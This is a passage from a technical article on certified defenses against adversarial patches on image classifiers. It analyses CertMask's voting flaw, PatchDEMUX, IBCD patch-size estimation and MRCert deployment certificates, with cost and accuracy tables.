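Step 2 fails if the attacker gives the true class one extra vote. Suppose there are 12 masks, k is 2 and the image shows a dog. The model predicts "dog" under the two masks that hide the patch. The patch is visible under the other ten, so a proof has to allow for any labels there. Suppose that, of those ten votes, "dog" gets one, "fox" gets two and seven other classes get one each. "Dog" then has three votes in total, and only "fox" has exactly two, so CertMask returns "fox" as the certified prediction.

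A cruder attack can also work. With the default tiling, a patch whose edges line up with the masks' edges fits inside 4 × 3 = 12 masks instead of six. If the attacker wins all the other 1,164 votes, no class has exactly six votes, and step 3 returns the attacker's class.

This argument is inferred from the rule as published rather than taken from a published refutation. A certificate has to rule out every patch, even though building one that produces a particular pattern of votes may be difficult in practice. Lyu and colleagues say that they make no assumptions about how the attacker generates the patch.

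The paper's four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover every patch position, not whether the voting rule then returns the right label, so they do not resolve the objection. The paper defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a certification procedure verifies that no allowed patch changes the prediction, but it does not describe that procedure.

### Why a better voting rule would not help

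A road sign could show its speed limit twice, in opposite corners, in digits small enough for a patch to cover. One photograph shows "50" in both corners, and another is identical except that it shows "80" in both. No single mask hides both copies of the limit, so a classifier that can read it from either corner classifies both photographs correctly under every mask.

An attacker can produce exactly the same image by changing one "50" in the first photograph to "80" or one "80" in the second photograph to "50". Any defense has to give this image one label, which is wrong for one of the two originals. A certificate that depends only on the predictions under single masks would certify both originals, so it cannot guarantee recovery, no matter how many masks hide each patch position or how the defense counts the votes.

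Two-mask correctness avoids the problem because some pair of masks hides both numbers, so the classifier receives the same image for both originals. It cannot classify both correctly, so at most one gets a certificate.

If the classifier labels an image correctly under each mask applied alone, a patch attack on that image is guaranteed to be detectable, as in the Minority Reports defense. Step 1 of CertMask is therefore safe for such images, and replacing steps 2 and 3 with an alarm would make CertMask a sound detector. Detection needs only one mask over each patch position, so the sixfold coverage would add forward passes but no protection.

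CertMask's reported accuracies look like detection results, because its 75.5% is close to the 74.3% and 74.6% that Minority Reports and ViP had already reached for certified detection with vision transformers. When Lyu and colleagues raised k from 1 to 6 for a 3% patch, certified accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.0%. This drop is expected if every masked prediction has to be right, because more masks give the classifier more chances to fail. Clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.5%, which would fit a vote over more masked predictions. Lyu and colleagues say it rose because a higher k reduces the number of masks, but in their formula the number of masks grows with k.

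Another of their experiments fits this reading. When they repeated the same grid of masks six times instead of shifting it, clean and certified accuracy were 82.0% and 78.6%, exactly as with k = 1. A repeated mask produces the same prediction, so the repeats add nothing. If these figures do measure agreement under single masks, the comparison behind the 13.4-point lead over PatchCleanser is between detection and recovery.

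### When one round of voting is enough

A plain majority vote can guarantee recovery if more than half of the masks hide the patch and the classifier is right under each of those masks, because the attacker then controls too few votes to win. Ordinary rectangular masks cannot meet this condition for every patch location. More than half of them would have to hide a patch in the top left corner and more than half would have to hide one in the bottom right, so at least one mask would have to hide both. That mask would cover the whole image, since it is a rectangle that includes opposite corners.

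A majority of masks that wrap around the image's edges can cover the patch, but only if the masks are very large. For a 32-pixel patch and evenly spread square masks, each mask must be at least 190 pixels wide and hide 72% of the image.

Smoothing hides most of the image for every prediction. With 19-pixel strips, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 of the 224 strips, so it cannot affect at least 174 of the predictions. One round is then enough, but smoothing is much less accurate than PatchCleanser.

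### Double masking for several labels

Some harder tasks still need only two masks at once. *PatchDEMUX* protects classifiers that list everything in a photograph, such as a dog, a bicycle and several people. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies double masking to each.

Each forward pass produces answers for all labels, and the defense stores the answers for each masked image and reuses them. With 36 masks, certifying every label therefore takes 666 passes in total, however many labels there are.

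Classification becomes slower, however, because labels can disagree under different masks and each disagreement requires its own second round. *PatchDEMUX* reports median times for 2,000 images from MS-COCO, a benchmark with 80 labels.

| Masks | No defense | One label defended | All 80 labels defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 ms | 201 ms | 317 ms |
| 16 | 31 ms | 675 ms | 1,892 ms |
| 36 | 31 ms | 1,451 ms | 5,669 ms |

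With 36 masks, defending all 80 labels together takes as long as about 182 forward passes, roughly four times the 47 for one label. Defending the labels in 80 separate runs would take almost two minutes. With four masks, defending all 80 together takes as long as about ten passes. Four masks can produce ten different images when applied singly and in pairs, so the typical photograph seems to need all ten.

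*PatchDEMUX* measures accuracy by average precision, which combines the share of reported labels that are right with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. With 36 masks and a 2% patch, the defense lowered average precision on clean MS-COCO images from 91.1% to 85.3%, and certified average precision was 41.8%. Using 16 masks instead of 36 lowered no measurement by more than two points and cut the median time by two thirds.

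The stored predictions also allow a tighter certificate without extra forward passes. Suppose the labels "dog", "bicycle" and "people" all fail their individual certificates. The failing pairs of masks show that a patch in the bottom left corner might remove the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top might remove the people. A single patch cannot be in both places, so at least one of the three labels survives. This method raised certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%.

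### When the defender does not know the patch size

PatchCleanser requires an upper limit on the size of the patch. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, try to estimate the size from the attacked image itself. Their method, IBCD, assumes that the patch covers no more than a quarter of the image, which makes it at most 112 pixels wide on ImageNet. It works as follows:

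1. Run double masking with masks large enough for the largest allowed patch, and record the label it finds.
2. Shrink the masks and look for a first mask whose label stays the same under every second mask and matches the recorded one.
3. Repeat until no such mask exists. The last size that passed becomes the estimate of the patch size.
4. Run PatchCleanser with masks chosen for that estimate.

The search can also skip masks that do not overlap the larger mask that hid the patch in the previous round. On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the number of searches, for example from 286 to 138 for a 7-pixel patch.

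To prove that the estimate is large enough, Yang and colleagues assume that the patch misleads the classifier whenever any of its pixels is visible. An attacker can easily break this assumption with a weaker patch that works only when most of it is visible. A mask slightly smaller than the patch would then restore the right label, and the method would underestimate the patch's size. PatchCleanser would run with masks too small to hide the whole patch, and its guarantee would no longer apply. The experiments could not reveal this problem because they simulated only patches that mislead the classifier whenever any part is visible.

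The estimate is also unnecessary for the images on which the method is sound. The method relies on the largest masks to find the right label in the first step, so the defender could return that label immediately. For other images, the first label may be wrong, and the later steps can't be certified. These images are the large majority on ImageNet when the masks have to be this big.

In the simulations, the method always overestimated the patch size, which lowered certified accuracy. For a 30-pixel patch, it estimated 51 pixels, and PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.9% to 53.3%. For a 70-pixel patch, it estimated 107 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 43.4% to 22.9%.

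The same measurements also cast doubt on one of CertMask's comparisons. Lyu and colleagues report that for 130-pixel patches, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to nearly zero, while CertMask's is about 66.8%. However, Yang and colleagues measured 15.6% for PatchCleanser at 131 pixels.

### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

All of these certificates apply to clean test images with known labels. Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert (2026) to issue certificates after deployment, when the defender doesn't know the right label or whether the image already carries a patch. They assume that every input is either clean or a clean image with one patch added.

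Suppose the defense can prove that no single patch would change the label it returns for the input. If the input already contains a patch, the proof also covers the clean original, because restoring the original pixels in that region counts as applying another patch. The defense must therefore return the same label for both images, and the defender can establish this without seeing the original.

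Double masking cannot provide this proof for an input whose patch has fooled the network, because its check then fails. The proof would also have to cover images with a second patch, which a defense built for one patch may mislabel.

MRCert handles clean, patched and doubly patched images differently. It chooses a label in four steps:

1. If the network gives the unmasked image and every image under two masks the same label, return that label.
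2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
4. If all of this fails, return the network's prediction for the unmasked image.

A label from step 1 gets a certificate if it also stays the same under every combination of three masks. A label from step 2 gets one if at least one mask's label stays the same when any three more masks are added, for a total of four at once. Labels from steps 3 and 4 get no certificate.

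For example, a patch might make the network label a photograph of a dog "cat". With the mask that hides the patch, the label is "dog", so step 1 fails. In step 2, the label is still "dog" when the defense adds any two other masks to that one, so MRCert returns "dog". If the label also stays the same with any three others added, MRCert certifies it.

Step 2 has to add two masks because the image might contain two patches. Suppose the starting mask misses both, and the attacker has made the model label the masked image "fox". Adding one mask can hide only one of the patches, and the other might keep the label at "fox". Adding two can hide both and restore the correct label, "dog", so the false label fails the test. The image then moves on to step 3, where the right pair of masks hides both patches and two more masks test the result. MRCert does not certify doubly patched images, but it has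 to label them correctly for the certificate on the singly patched image to be true.

Zhou and colleagues also describe round-trip certification, which researchers can test for on clean images. If the network gives the correct label under every combination of four masks, MRCert will return that label and issue a certificate for every possible patched version of the image. The condition is the same as the one for recovery from two patches with double masking.

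### What three and four masks cost

Each additional mask applied at once greatly increases the number of different masked images. The table gives the number needed for a complete check with PatchCleanser's default set of 36 masks and with a smaller set of 12.

| Guarantee | Masks at once | Masked images, 36 masks | Masked images, 12 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of one patch | 1 | 36 | 12 |
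| Recovery from one patch | 2 | 666 | 78 |
| MRCert certificate for a clean input | 3 | 7,806 | 298 |
| MRCert certificate for every patched version | 4 | 66,711 | 793 |

If a mask can be used more than once, 36 masks give 8,436 combinations of three and 82,251 of four, but the repeats produce no new images.

Zhou and colleagues do not state how many masks they used. They built MRCert on the PatchCURE network that divides the image into 14 columns of tokens and shares its first six layers across masks. By PatchCURE's default rule, this network needs 12 masks against a 32-pixel patch and 13 against a 16-pixel patch. With 13 masks, a complete check takes 1,092 masked predictions, each of which reruns only the last six layers.

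MRCert took 34 hours to certify the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image. At the same speed per prediction, certifying the set with 36 masks would take three to four months.

With PatchCleanser, only researchers need to run certification, but MRCert runs it in deployment on every image that needs a certificate. MRCert also needs more predictions for classification, because step 1 checks all pairs of masks before it returns a label, even for an ordinary clean image. With 36 masks, this would take 666 masked predictions, compared with 36 for PatchCleanser when the first-round labels agree.

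Using a dozen masks keeps the number of predictions manageable but hides much more of the image. Against a 32-pixel patch, each mask covers three of the 14 columns, so four masks can hide 12 columns and leave 14% of the features visible. Against a 16-pixel patch, each mask covers two columns, so four masks leave at least six visible. Four of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks would hide at most a third of the image.

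The version of PatchCURE whose masks each cover 2 by 2 groups would also leave more visible, since four masks hide at most 16 of the 49 groups. Zhou and colleagues state that this version cannot handle two patches because the masks would hide all its features, but with 36 masks, the obstacle is more likely to be the computation.

### How often MRCert can issue a certificate

The table gives results on clean ImageNet images. The voting defense, an earlier one by the same group, shows the network 19-pixel strips and can also issue certificates in deployment.

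| Patch width | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Strip voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | – |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | Strip voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | – |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

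MRCert keeps almost all of PatchCURE's clean accuracy, but its ordinary certified accuracy is 5.7 points lower for the smaller patch and 13.9 points lower for the larger one, because its certificates require three masks instead of two. Round-trip certification requires four masks, and its rate drops from 38.7% for the smaller patch to 15.6% for the larger one, as expected when so few columns remain visible.

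Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with real patches, using 80 random starting points per image and 150 optimisation steps from each. With 16-pixel patches, MRCert returned the right label and a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the network. PatchCURE certified none of these, as the theory requires, but it labelled more of the patched images correctly overall (67.6%, compared with 62.4% for MRCert). With 32-pixel patches, the share of fooled images that MRCert certified fell to 24.8%.

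The attack targeted the underlying network, not MRCert's own steps, so an attack designed for MRCert might leave fewer images with a certificate. Such an attack could not remove the certificate from an image that meets the round-trip condition. The 35.1% is slightly lower than the 38.7% in the table because it excludes patched images that did not fool the network. Among all 500 patched images, 44.2% received the right label and a certificate.

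A certificate proves that the defense would have returned the same label without the patch. That label may still be wrong, because the network may misclassify the clean photograph. The certificate also does not cover an input that already has two patches, because the assumption behind the proof is then false.

Strip voting still takes much less computation to certify an image in deployment, equivalent to about 34 full forward passes, compared with about 550 for a complete MRCert check with 13 masks. On ImageNet, MRCert's clean accuracy is about 10 points higher, and its round-trip certified accuracy is 8.2 or 3.5 points higher, depending on the patch size. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, strip voting has slightly higher round-trip certified accuracy (28.6% compared with 28.2%), but its clean accuracy is 8.3 points lower.
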